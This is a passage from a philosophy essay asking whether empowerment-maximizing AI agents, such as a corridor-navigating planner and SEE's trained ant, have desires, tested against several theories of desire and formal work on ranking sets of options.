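One test would be to fix the ball to the floor after training. If the ant still walked to the ball, that would show only that it can't tell the ball is fixed or that it is following a habit. The researchers could instead include visibly marked fixed balls in training. An ant that learned to ignore them would be responding to the difference between a ball it can move and one it can't. But a good classifier would also give low estimates near marked balls, so the ant could have learned this from the estimate alone. To rule that out, the researchers would need a case where the classifier overrates some marked balls and the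 ant avoids those too, against its own reward.

The ant's acting network chooses actions without predicting reward. In Craftax-Classic, a single network predicts, for each of the 17 possible actions, the discounted total of the empowerment estimates that would follow. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random choice during training. Turner's argument that reward drops out of the calculation once learning stops therefore fits the ant better than the game player, whose choices normally depend on predicted reward.

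The forecast still comes from past training. Like a planner with learned ratings, the game player would behave the same way if someone altered the classifier after learning had stopped, and it would keep valuing any state that the classifier had overrated during training.

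## Applying theories of desire to the agent

Moving the ball or altering the classifier can help show which quantity steers an agent. Whether the agent also desires that quantity depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about. Comparing two agents shows most of the differences between their theories. One is the corridor robot, a planner that applies an empowerment formula to its model of the rooms. The other is SEE's ant, whose trained policy picks its movements without computing empowerment.

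### Acting on one's beliefs

On the action-based theory, a desire is a disposition to act. The woman who stutters is a problem for this theory, so its defenders usually add beliefs to the definition. In Michael Smith's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to desire p is to have a disposition to act in whichever ways one thinks will probably lead to p. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who desires p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if her beliefs were true.

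Both versions can explain why the robot walks to the console whose cable has been cut. If its model were accurate, walking there would give it control over eight lamps. We can therefore attribute to it a desire for control and a false belief about where to get it.

We could equally say that the agent wants a high estimate of its control, because under Stalnaker's formula we consider worlds where the agent's beliefs are true, and in those worlds its estimate is high exactly where it has a lot of control.

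The robot can't be acting to bring about the estimates it makes before it moves. It computes 3 bits for the console and 2 bits for the workshop, and these figures help it choose where to go. Walking to the console can't produce or raise either figure, because both were computed before the walk began.

The remaining question is whether the robot wants a high figure in its memory after it arrives. Smith's formula covers any action the agent believes would work, so we can keep the robot's empowerment formula fixed, vary its beliefs about means, and see what it does. If it learns that a door leads to a room with ten working lamps, it goes there. But if it scores every option with its present formula, it ignores the terminal that would write 99 into its memory. So the action-based theory rules out a desire for a high figure in this robot, but only by appeal to cases where the robot foresees that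 the figure will not match its actual control.

The robot wants control over whatever its formula counts. If the formula counts readings, the robot gets what it wants in the booth with the dial. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that identifying values with representations of reward or expected value gives an incomplete account of values in humans and other animals. The same seems true of the robot, because what it pursues depends so much on which variables its designer chose to count.

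The theory also gives a strange result for greedy planners. The greedy agent in the 3-bit room stays put even when its model includes the 6-bit hall beyond the corridor, so it is not disposed to do what it believes would give it the most control. By Smith's formula, it wants as much control as it can have one step from now.

The ant is harder to fit into the theory. Smith's test requires changing an agent's beliefs while keeping its desires the same. The robot's world model and empowerment formula are separate parts of its program, so an engineer can replace either one. The ant has a network that turns its joint angles and positions into its next movement, and no one has found a part of it that amounts to a belief about where walking leads. If the ant has no beliefs, only the simple formula applies to it. That formula implies that the ant wants to walk to the middle, but also that the stutterer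 wants to stutter.

SEE's game player is an intermediate case because its network predicts the total of the empowerment estimates that would follow each action. We might read these predictions as beliefs about future reward, in which case the agent acts like someone who wants reward. We might also read them as the strength of its inclination towards each action, where the inclination isn't aimed at anything beyond the action itself. The network stores only the totals, so it has no separate belief about means that an experimenter could change.

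The main objection to the theory is that a disposition isn't enough for desire. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want to turn on radios. The maze planner resembles him because it never uses the options it has in its best cell.

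A defender can reply that the planner's disposition is much richer than Radioman's, because it responds to everything in the model that affects what the planner could do, such as a wall being moved. But if we enriched Radioman in the same way, so that he planned routes to radios and checked whether they had batteries, he would still seem to lack something, perhaps any sense that radios are worth turning on. Someone who thinks this missing element is essential to desire will deny that the planner has desires.

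Dennis Stampe's objection is easier to answer. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way. He meets Smith's condition without wanting to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this result by identifying desires with states whose function is to produce action, since causing double faults isn't the function of a nervous belief about serving. On their view the robot's empowerment formula can still count as a desire, because its function is to move the robot, provided that an engineer can give a state a function as evolution can.

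### Constituting something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly look in the brain for whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire, and identify it as the system that learns from reward. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning. In Schroeder's terms, an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive that learning.

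Pober repeats their example of Juan, a beginner dancing with an experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wants the smile, presumably as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval. He keeps the desire when asleep, because his brain is still organized so that representing approval would help produce the signal.

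On this theory, what the ant wants depends on which representation drives its learning. In SEE, this is the empowerment estimate. The estimate can be too high or too low, and Schroeder takes the capacity to misrepresent as a mark of representation.

On this theory, an agent desires what the representation represents. When the sight of food drives a dog's learning, the dog wants food, not an image of food. So if the estimate represents control, the ant wants control, even in runs where the estimate is far too high. Nothing in the apparatus represents the reward signal, so the theory gives us no reason to think the ant wants the signal.

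That argument assumes that the estimate represents control. We could describe the overfitted classifier as representing control badly, or as accurately representing accidental details of its training examples. The reward-based theory can't determine which description is correct without a theory of representation.

Pober also argues that the brain's computation of received reward can't misrepresent how much reward the organism is getting, because getting reward just is the output of that computation. Likewise, whatever empowerment figure the ant receives is its reward, so the figure can't be wrong as a reward. But the figure is also an estimate of the ant's control, and that estimate can be wrong by any amount. The ant's desire for control can therefore go unsatisfied while its reward is at its highest.

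The theory has odd results when learning stops. If someone pauses the training program, the ant may keep its desires, as Juan does when he sleeps. But if someone copies the acting network into a robot without the training program, the robot has no desires, because nothing in it could produce a learning signal, even though it walks exactly as before. A planner that never learns from reward also has no desires, however well it plans. But the encyclopedia notes that a creature that by nature can't move or feel could have desires if it represents things and learns in the right way.

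Many people will find this hard to accept, because the corridor robot looks through windows, abandons bad plans and avoids engineers who would reverse its measure. Arpaly and Schroeder reply to such objections by comparing desire with water. People learn the word "water" without learning that water is H₂O, yet water is H₂O. By this argument, something that behaves like a desire may not be one. The reply is strongest for humans and other mammals, which share a reward system. It is weaker for planners, because the theory started from the causes of action, and a planner's formula causes its actions.

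Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one as an adult. His mouth waters, but the bar is much too sweet. If we desire whatever actually rewards the learning system, Homer didn't want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar, so he proposes that we desire something when the reward system expects it to be rewarding.

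He also argues from timing, using an experiment with monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. A monkey got apple juice if it pressed the correct one of two levers when a light blinked. At first the learning signal came with the juice, and after practice it came with the light. The standard formula for the signal shows why. It adds the reward just received to the reward now expected, then subtracts the reward expected a moment before. Let the juice be worth 1:

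first trials, juice arrives: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1

later trials, light blinks: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1

later trials, juice arrives: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

A desire that causes the monkey to press the lever must be active before the press. Only the expectation of reward is active then, because the monkey receives the reward afterward.

SEE's game player fits Pober's theory better than the ant does, because it computes an expected total whenever it chooses. If it heads for a state that its classifier once overrated, it is in Homer's position, wanting to be in that state on Pober's theory but not on the original theory. However, Pober's full definition also requires that cues for the desired thing can produce a learning signal. In a brain, expecting and learning go together, but once the game player's training stops, it still has expectations and can no longer learn from them.

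Julia Haas, in a guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers of mind, holds that an organism desires p if it unconsciously attributes either reward or expected value to p. Her theory covers instrumental desires too, so the game player could want a crafting table for what it leads to, even after training has ended.

### What learning gave a state the job of doing

Fred Dretske's theory could help explain what the ant's estimate represents, because it ties what a state represents to the state's history. In his example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, and it learns this partly because the state is correlated with pellets. Learning gives the state the function of indicating pellets, and Dretske holds that the bird now pecks because it thinks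 there are pellets in front of it.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this counts systems that pursue nothing as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into categories, learns to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

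Butlin therefore also requires that an agent's learning be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and must serve to promote some particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. Reinforcement learning usually meets this requirement. On his account, the systems that meet it are also the ones that have goals.

The ant is an agent by this standard, because during its 100 steps it learned to make movements that took it somewhere better. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after training stops, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. So the copied network keeps its goals on Butlin's theory, although it loses its desires on Schroeder's.

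On Butlin's account, the corridor robot is not an agent if engineers supplied its model, because planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency. The program that looks up a planner's moves in a table is not an agent either. Butlin discusses a similar case, a network trained to imitate a reinforcement learner's behaviour, and denies that it is an agent because its own training was not sensitive to instrumental value.

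An empowerment planner that learned its own model, like the one Jung and colleagues built, is a borderline case of agency on Butlin's account. Butlin counts the planning algorithm R-Max as an agent. R-Max learns what follows from each action and how much reward each state brings, then searches several steps ahead. The empowerment planner also learns what follows from each action, but it gets no reward, and no sensor reading counts as better than another. On a strict reading of Butlin's account, it therefore has no feedback to promote. But Butlin counts R-Max as an agent because it chooses actions for what they contribute later, and the empowerment planner does that too.

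The ant's goal seems to be a high estimate rather than control. Training strengthened some habits because they raised the reward, and in the successful runs they raised it by taking the ant to places where it had more control. But training would have kept the habits if the estimate had been high without the control, as it did in the overfitted runs, and would not have kept them if the ant had gained control without a high estimate.

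Philosophers have long argued over a similar case. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves across its view, including flies, so we might say its snapping is aimed at flies or at small dark things. A common argument for flies is that snapping at small dark things helped frogs leave more descendants because those things were usually flies.

A parallel argument supports control as the goal. Butlin points out that forms of learning get functions of their own from evolution or from designers. SEE's researchers wanted an estimate of empowerment, and when one classifier produced an ant that hardly moved, they chose another as the default for the continuous worlds. Selection therefore happened twice. Training selected habits that raised the estimate, and the researchers selected an estimator that led to what they regarded as control. If the second round counts, the successful ants have control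 as their goal. I would give the researchers' choice less weight than evolution has in the frog's case, because their purposes shaped the estimator and the ant's network learned only from the estimator's output.

Butlin warns that his account of goals doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. On his account, saying that an ant has a high estimate as its goal means that this is the standard by which its movements succeed or fail. Most people mean a good deal more than that by wanting something.

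Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or design could set up the same arrangement. A simple answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He thinks a better answer might start from the idea that agents must have some independence from what their designers knew, but he accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the purposes of his argument.

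The requirement has a drawback. Butlin accepts that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance formed an exact replica of a living adult, the replica would not be an agent at first. He would presumably have to say the same of a file of random numbers that happened to match the ant's network exactly.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers a rival criterion for agency, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This criterion nearly reverses Butlin's results. The corridor robot easily qualifies, even if engineers wrote its model, because computing empowerment requires working out what would follow from actions the robot will never take. The ant has no known model of outcomes, so it has no clear claim to agency. Butlin also gives weight to such models in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), which holds that learning systems that search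 ahead with a model are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

### Having something to lose

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, approach the question through enactivism. Enactivists hold that things matter to an organism because it has to keep acting to go on existing, a condition they call precarious. In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke complained that roboticists usually supply a robot's values from outside, so events matter to the designer but not to the robot. They called for artificial agents that maintain their own identity under precarious conditions.

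Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment can provide the values for such an agent. They treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, since an agent with no influence over what it perceives can't do anything to recover. A switched-off robot with a full battery still has energy, but its empowerment is zero. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so, which they compare to the way a living body maintains itself.

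An agent's expected empowerment also falls when it is in danger. In their example, an agent crosses a narrow bridge in a wind. Near the edge, it is more likely to fall, after which it could do nothing, so its expected empowerment is lower there. This makes the edge bad for the agent without a designer having to label it as dangerous. In a simulation they cite, empowerment maximizers stayed alive even when energy was very scarce.

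They conclude that empowerment is an intrinsic value for an agent with a precarious existence, and that it expresses genuine concern if Froese and Ziemke are right about what concern requires. They concede that maximizing empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, and that their argument assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings without showing that the agent maintains one.

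A sceptic can reply that "intrinsic" has two meanings here. Guckelsberger and Salge call empowerment intrinsic because it depends only on the agent's own actions and sensors, not on an outside goal. A desire is intrinsic if its object is wanted for its own sake, and instrumental if its object is wanted as a means to something else. On their account, empowerment matters to the agent because it keeps the agent in existence, so a desire for it looks instrumental.

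The link between empowerment and survival is also looser than they suggest. A patient under general anaesthetic can't influence what she perceives, but her body keeps functioning and she wakes up when the drug wears off. Conversely, a robot that looks only five steps ahead could sit in the booth with 3 bits of empowerment until five steps before its battery died. A longer horizon would let the formula account for both the waking and the dying, but the result would then depend on how long a horizon the designer picks.

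Existing agents have little to lose in any case. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain the requirement as a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that the whole would fall apart if that support stopped. They say it has proved difficult to design artificial agents that physically produce and maintain themselves. SEE's game player can die, but its neural network survives and starts the next episode. SEE also left health out of the variables that count, so injuries affected the player's empowerment only if they changed what it could do with its inventory.

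Kiverstein and colleagues describe a less demanding strategy, in which robots develop self-sustaining habits of sensing and moving, and the habits themselves are precarious. Such a robot might have something at stake without a metabolism. Neither the corridor robot nor the ant has such habits, so on the enactive view neither desires anything.

### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given on 1 May, begins with a puzzle about people. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward teaches the agent and is also what the agent aims to maximize. To teach, it should be something simple and inborn, like a response to sweet food. But if the inborn signal is what people aim at, then science and love are only ways of setting it off, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that does so. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people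 acquire, such as proving a theorem, it's hard to explain how they acquired the goals, since learning already needs something to aim at.

He solves this by separating the two roles. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the agent aims at that quantity. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina help us judge how far away an object is, but our judgement is about the object, not the retina. A manufactured signal is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knows where it came from can discount it. An earlier essay, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, makes a similar proposal, using the example of someone who tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good.

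Empowerment is an unusually clear case to try this on, because we can say what the hidden quantity would be. Suppose half of the rooms in a building would give a robot 3 bits of control and the other half none. A detector lights up in 90% of the good rooms and 20% of the bad ones. The robot enters a room and the detector lights up. The probability that the room is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

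so the robot can expect about 2.45 bits of control. Now suppose the robot switched on the light itself. It would have lit up in either kind of room, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the robot expects 1.5 bits, as it did before. If the robot wants control and knows this, it has no reason to touch the light. A robot that wanted the light to be on would switch it on everywhere.

This protects against the terminal that writes 99 into memory, but not against the booth if the robot aims at control over its readings, because the booth does provide that control and the evidence for it is sound.

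The corridor robot fits the theory well, because it looks through the window to find out how much control the console offers. Unlike people, it needs evidence only about the world, not about what it is aiming at. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses planners that can't query the reward function about hypothetical situations and have to learn about it from the rewards they receive. An empowerment planner, by contrast, can apply its formula to any situation it can model.

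The ant receives a reward that could be evidence about its control. De Font-Reaulx shows that the ordinary learning rule still works if the signal is only evidence of a hidden quantity. In small, fully tabulated worlds, the learned values converge on that quantity as long as the signal is right on average. The ant's estimates don't meet that condition. For example, the cautious decoder for the two buttons tends towards 0.41 bits when the truth is 0.50, and more practice would not correct it. An overfitted classifier is systematically misleading, and de Font-Reaulx says the rule fails in that case.

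Applying the theory to the ant raises a more basic problem. The same learning rule fits an agent that treats the signal as evidence of control and an agent whose target is the signal itself. The two would behave differently only if the first could recognize a misleading signal and discount it. Nothing suggests that the ant can do this, so saying that its target is control adds nothing to the simpler description that training raises the reward.

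Critics of the theory ask what basic value is supposed to be. De Font-Reaulx replies with the example of Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing in the world is holy. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives a similar answer: we can learn about Harry Potter from books and films, and about our own values from reward signals, though neither is a physical thing. The example of Kurt shows that a mind can aim at a quantity that doesn't exist. But we can't identify Kurt's target by looking at the world, so the evidence for any particular target has to come from the structure of the mind. The robot has an explicit formula that provides this evidence, but no equivalent is known in the ant.

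### Feeling, and desire as a useful description

Some philosophers would reject all these verdicts because they think desire requires feeling. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in p seeming true and displeasure in p seeming false. Galen Strawson argues for this theory partly because he thinks desire requires consciousness. He thinks we can conceive of creatures that could never act but would still have desires, because some things would please them. No one has produced evidence that the robot or the ant enjoys anything, so on this theory we have no reason to think they have desires.

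Carolyn Morillo instead identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine, which acts as a learning signal in the brain's reward system. Schroeder points out that some drugs cause pleasure without going through this system, and that rats that have lost it still seem to enjoy tastes. This evidence suggests that the learning signal is more likely to be a cause of pleasure than pleasure itself, so a similar signal in a machine probably wouldn't show that the machine feels pleasure.

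We can also use the word "desire" in a weaker sense. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever would be rational given them. On a modest view of this strategy, an empowerment maximizer "wants" control in the sense that describing it this way predicts its behavior well. This works very well for the corridor robot, since we can use its model and formula to predict its choice among rooms that nobody has built yet. If we instead described it as wanting a high stored figure, we would wrongly expect it to visit the terminal.

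For the ant, "it wants control over its body and position" and "it wants to be in the middle" lead to the same predictions in the arena where it trained. The predictions would differ in an arena with a trap at the centre. If the policy still walked there, it would be easier to predict by assuming that it wants to be in the middle. On the modest view, there may be no further fact about what it wants.

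One objection is that this makes desires too easy to have. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that we can model two swinging pendulums as if each were inferring the hidden state of the other, and remark that "this is only a description." One could reply that talk of inference doesn't help us predict pendulums, because their physics is simple enough to use directly, whereas predicting the robot from its circuits would be hopeless. But then, strangely, whether the robot has desires would depend partly on how good we are at predicting it from its circuits.

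Haas raises the possibility of replacing the everyday notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value, because they are precise enough to use directly in explanations. We might lose little by doing this for the ant, since we could just say that it learned from an empowerment estimate. For the robot, the technical notions would not be enough. We could say that the console had a high expected value, but we'd also want to say that the robot reached it and did not get what it wanted, and for that we need to know what would have satisfied it.

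The table gives the result for each theory. "Control" means control over the variables that the formula or the estimator counts.

| Theory | Corridor robot | SEE's ant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act on beliefs | Wants control | No desire, or a bare tendency to walk to the middle | Radioman would want to turn on radios |
| Constituting something as a reward | No desire, because it doesn't learn from reward | Wants control while it can still learn, if its estimate represents control | A robot that plans and adapts would want nothing |
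| Expecting reward | No desire | Doubtful for the ant; the game player wants what it expects to be rewarding | In a machine, expectations can outlast the learning |
| Job acquired through learning | No goal if engineers supplied the model | Its goal is a high estimate, or control if the researchers' choices count | Two identical systems could differ in their goals |
| Precarious existence | No desire | No desire | Control seems to be a means to survival |
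| Reward as evidence | Wants control | No sign of a target beyond the reward | One learning rule fits both readings |
| Disposition to feel pleasure | No evidence of desire | No evidence of desire | Hard to test in a machine |
| Useful description | "Wants control" predicts it well | "Wants the middle" may predict it as well as "wants control" | Desire depends partly on the observer |

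## Judging whether a desire for open options is coherent

Suppose the corridor robot does want control over as many outcomes as it can get, and wants nothing else. This is an odd desire. Someone who keeps a corkscrew in a drawer expects that she or a guest will want wine one day. The robot doesn't expect to want any of the outcomes it keeps within reach, so it is hard to see why it wants to keep them there.

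### Options for something

An option is always an option to do something, and all of its worth may come from that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about final ends, the things people want for their own sake. A means is worth having only if it leads to a final end. Frankfurt argued that people would have no purposeful activity without final ends. He also thought that final ends are useful to us because they give us something worth doing. On this view, options are worthless to an agent that has no final end to use them for.

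The examples that motivate empowerment seem to support this objection. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a bank account all measure the options available. But the bacterium, the chimpanzee and the account holder already have ends, or at least something like ends, that the options serve, such as surviving or mating. The empowerment formula measures the options without including those ends.

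The political philosopher Ian Carter makes an argument that could help the robot. He argues that freedom has value independent of the value of the particular things a person is free to do. One reason is that we don't know which of our possible actions will turn out to matter, so it makes sense to want freedom in general and not only the freedom to do what we now think worthwhile. Suppes (1987), in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, finds a similar argument in Friedrich Hayek, who held that we should favour a wide range of freedom because nobody can predict which new ways of doing things will develop.

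Carter's argument from ignorance doesn't quite apply to the robot, because it works for an agent that doesn't yet know its ends, and the robot has none to discover. Similarly, money is worth having even if its owner has no purchase in mind, but it would be useless to someone who would never want to buy anything. Klyubin and colleagues had Carter's kind of agent in mind. They suggest that empowerment could guide an organism where it has no more specific drive yet, and that evolution might later turn empowerment into specialized drives.

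A simpler reply is that if we keep asking what someone wants a thing for, we eventually come to something she wants for its own sake. If open options are that final end for the robot, it needs no further reason to want them. Frankfurt could still say that they make a poor final end because they leave the agent so little to do, but a desire for something pointless can still be coherent. To show that this one is incoherent, a critic would have to show that nothing would count as satisfying it, that it ranks situations inconsistently, or that the agent could never act on it without defeating it.

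### What would satisfy it

The claim that a robot could turn on any of four patterns of light is about the robot and its surroundings, and it can be true even if the robot never touches a switch. So a desire for open options has a satisfaction condition, provided we specify which variables count, how finely the agent distinguishes their values, and how many steps ahead it looks.

We also have to say how much empowerment the agent wants. In the ten-by-ten maze, the best cell offers 6.41 bits of empowerment over ten steps. An agent that wants at least 5 bits is satisfied there and in many other cells, but an agent that wants as many bits as possible is satisfied only there. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment can be unbounded in a continuous world, so an agent there that wants as much as possible might always be able to do better. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible is in the same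 position, and we understand what she wants because we know which of two outcomes would suit her better.

An agent with a five-step horizon counts the readings it could produce five steps from now, and each reading counts the same wherever it might lead. Even an agent that adds up empowerment over all future steps starts from these counts. The formula therefore avoids the circularity a critic might suspect, in which the agent values each outcome only for the options it opens up, and those options only for further options, so that nothing ever gives any of them a value.

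### Ranking sets of options

Economists have studied a similar problem, which is how to compare menus by the freedom of choice they offer. An obvious rule is that a menu gives at least as much freedom as any smaller menu it contains. This rule can't compare a menu of tea and milk with a menu of coffee and juice, because neither contains the other. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu found a way to compare every pair. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), they made three assumptions:

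- All menus with one item give the same freedom. A menu with only tea ranks level with a menu with only coffee.
- Two items give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing an item that both contain, doesn't change how they rank.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank menus by the number of items. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with drinks. {tea} ranks level with {coffee}, so if we add milk to both, {tea, milk} ranks level with {coffee, milk}. {milk} ranks level with {juice}, so if we add coffee to both, {coffee, milk} ranks level with {coffee, juice}. So {tea, milk} ranks level with {coffee, juice}, and the same argument shows that any two menus of two items are level. {tea, milk} ranks above {tea}, so if we add water to both, {tea, milk, water} ranks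 above {tea, water}. Since {tea, water} is level with every other menu of two items, any menu of three items ranks above any menu of two. The same steps work for larger menus.

In a world without chance, empowerment gives the same order, because it is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach. A maze cell from which the agent can reach 46 cells ranks above one from which it can reach 11, whichever cells they are. Empowerment also ranks states consistently in a noisy world, because it gives each state a single number and so can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

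The axioms compare only menus that the agent would certainly have, so they don't determine how it should choose between gambles. Suppose one door leads to four options, and another leads to eight options or one, with equal chances. The second door gives more options on average (4.5 against 4) but less empowerment, with an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 bits against 2. An agent that maximizes the average number of options takes the second door, and one that maximizes average empowerment takes the first. Both are consistent, and both agree with Pattanaik and Xu when the menus are certain.

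Foster finds that the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that all single-option menus give equal freedom. He weakens the other two assumptions, so that a second item need not add any freedom, and adding an item to two menus must preserve their ranking but removing one need not. The only rules that meet these weaker conditions still count items up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. So anyone who rejects counting will probably want to reject the claim that a menu with only a cure gives no more freedom than a menu with only a placebo. Someone can accept that claim about freedom and still think the menu with the cure is better to have.

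In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) show how a person's ranking of three small menus can reveal what she cares about. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee.

| What she cares about | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Only the drink she ends up with | {tea, coffee} level with {tea}, both above {coffee} |
| The drink, and also having a choice or being able to change her mind | {tea, coffee} above {tea}, {tea} above {coffee} |
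| Only having a choice | {tea, coffee} above {tea}, {tea} level with {coffee} |

All three rankings are consistent. A pure empowerment maximizer has the last one.

Suppes applies the last kind of ranking to real decisions. He doubts that anyone has a utility function that covers everything, including the value of being free to choose later, and thinks it is often reasonable to maximize that freedom instead of expected utility. One of his examples is choosing between a life of luxury with few choices and a modest life with many. Suppose the luxurious life is a single option worth 10, and each modest option is worth 2. Someone who looks only at the best option always chooses luxury. Someone who counts options chooses the modest life once it offers two. Someone who adds up the value of all the options, which Suppes calls being a Benthamite maximizer, chooses it once it offers six.

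### Options that barely differ

Counting options seems to give the wrong answer when the options are alike. One café sells tea, coffee and juice, and another sells three brands of the same black tea. Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks them equally, though most people would say the first offers more choice.

Whether empowerment has this problem depends on what we count as an option. Suppose a machine has a left button and a right button, which light different lamps, and a spare button that lights the same lamp as the left one. An agent with only the right button has 0 bits of empowerment, and so does an agent with only the spare. Adding the left button gives the first agent 1 bit but leaves the second at 0. So if we treat the buttons as the options, empowerment breaks the rule that adding the same option to two equally ranked menus leaves them equally ranked. This seems to be a point in its favour,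 because the spare button doesn't let an agent that has the left button do anything new.

The empowerment each café offers depends on the agent's sensor. If the sensor registers only the kind of drink, the café with three teas offers log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the other offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it also registers the brand, both offer about 1.58 bits.

Empowerment can also give partial credit. Suppose a third café sells two teas and coffee, and the sensor takes each tea for the other 11% of the time but never confuses tea with coffee. By themselves, the two teas give 0.50 bits, like the noisy buttons, which is as much as 2^0.50 = 1.41 perfectly distinct options would give. With the coffee, the café offers

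log₂ (1.41 + 1) = 1.27 bits

so the two teas count as more than one option and less than two.

The sensor's resolution therefore determines how many options there are, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent can use either a panel of six switches, which produces 64 patterns of light and so offers 6 bits, or a lever that slides along a metre of track. If the sensor reads the lever to the nearest ten centimetres, the lever has about ten positions and offers 3.3 bits. If it reads to the nearest millimetre, the lever has about a thousand positions and offers 10 bits. The agent's ranking is consistent in each case, but it chooses the panel when the sensor is coarse and the lever when the sensor is fine. Resolution doesn't determine which differences are worth caring about. Most people would choose the panel however sharp their eyesight, because they don't care exactly where a lever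 stands.

### Not knowing what one will want

In 1979 the economist David Kreps proposed a different account of the value of options, called "preference for flexibility", in which a person wants a larger menu because she doesn't know what she will feel like when the time comes to choose. Suppes states the two main requirements that Kreps places on her ranking of menus. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first must also make no difference.

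Foster describes a related proposal by Kenneth Arrow that puts numbers on this. Write down each set of tastes the person might turn out to have, find the best item on the menu for each, and average the results by probability. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that she will want tea tomorrow and a 30% chance that she will want coffee, and that getting the drink she wants is worth 1 and any other drink is worth nothing. Then

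tea only: 0.7

coffee only: 0.3

both: 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

If the menu adds a second brand of tea that she would never prefer to the first, the total stays at 1. Near-duplicates add no flexibility unless she might come to care about the difference, so this measure handles the three brands of tea without a sensor.

Now suppose Nora doesn't know what she will want, and all six rankings of tea, coffee and juice are equally likely. She gets 2 from her favourite, 1 from the next and 0 from the last. With one drink on the menu, she can expect 1. With two, there is a two-thirds chance that her favourite is there, and otherwise she gets her second choice, so she can expect 1.67. With all three, she gets 2. The menu's value depends only on how many drinks it has. Foster notes that Arrow's method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule when every order of preference is equally likely.

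A person who knows nothing about her future tastes may rank menus exactly as the empowerment maximizer does. But once Nora learns that she wants tea, a café that serves only tea is as good for her as any other. The empowerment maximizer never learns of such a preference, so it keeps preferring the longer menu. We couldn't tell from the choice of café alone whether the agent wanted open options for their own sake or was waiting to learn its goals.

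### Adapting to rewards that come later

Ji and colleagues prove a version of this idea for trained agents. Their agent first learns a set of skills without any reward. Then it learns which states are rewarding and picks the skill that will earn the most on average. The reward in each state is random, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. If the states count equally, every curve has the same width, so no state is more likely than another to matter. In a world with a finite number of states, the average reward J that the agent can expect satisfies

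J ≥ I / (c √(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the information, in nats, that the choice of skill carries about the later state (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The right-hand side is about half of I.

For the two noisy buttons, I is 0.50 bits, or 0.35 nats, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.17. With two lamps, the theorem's bell curves have a variance of 2, and an agent that learns the rewards and then picks the better button averages 0.62. An agent that had to choose before learning the rewards would average zero. The theorem gives a reason to want empowerment that doesn't depend on any particular goal, and it supports the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues that empowerment is useful for a wide range of goals.

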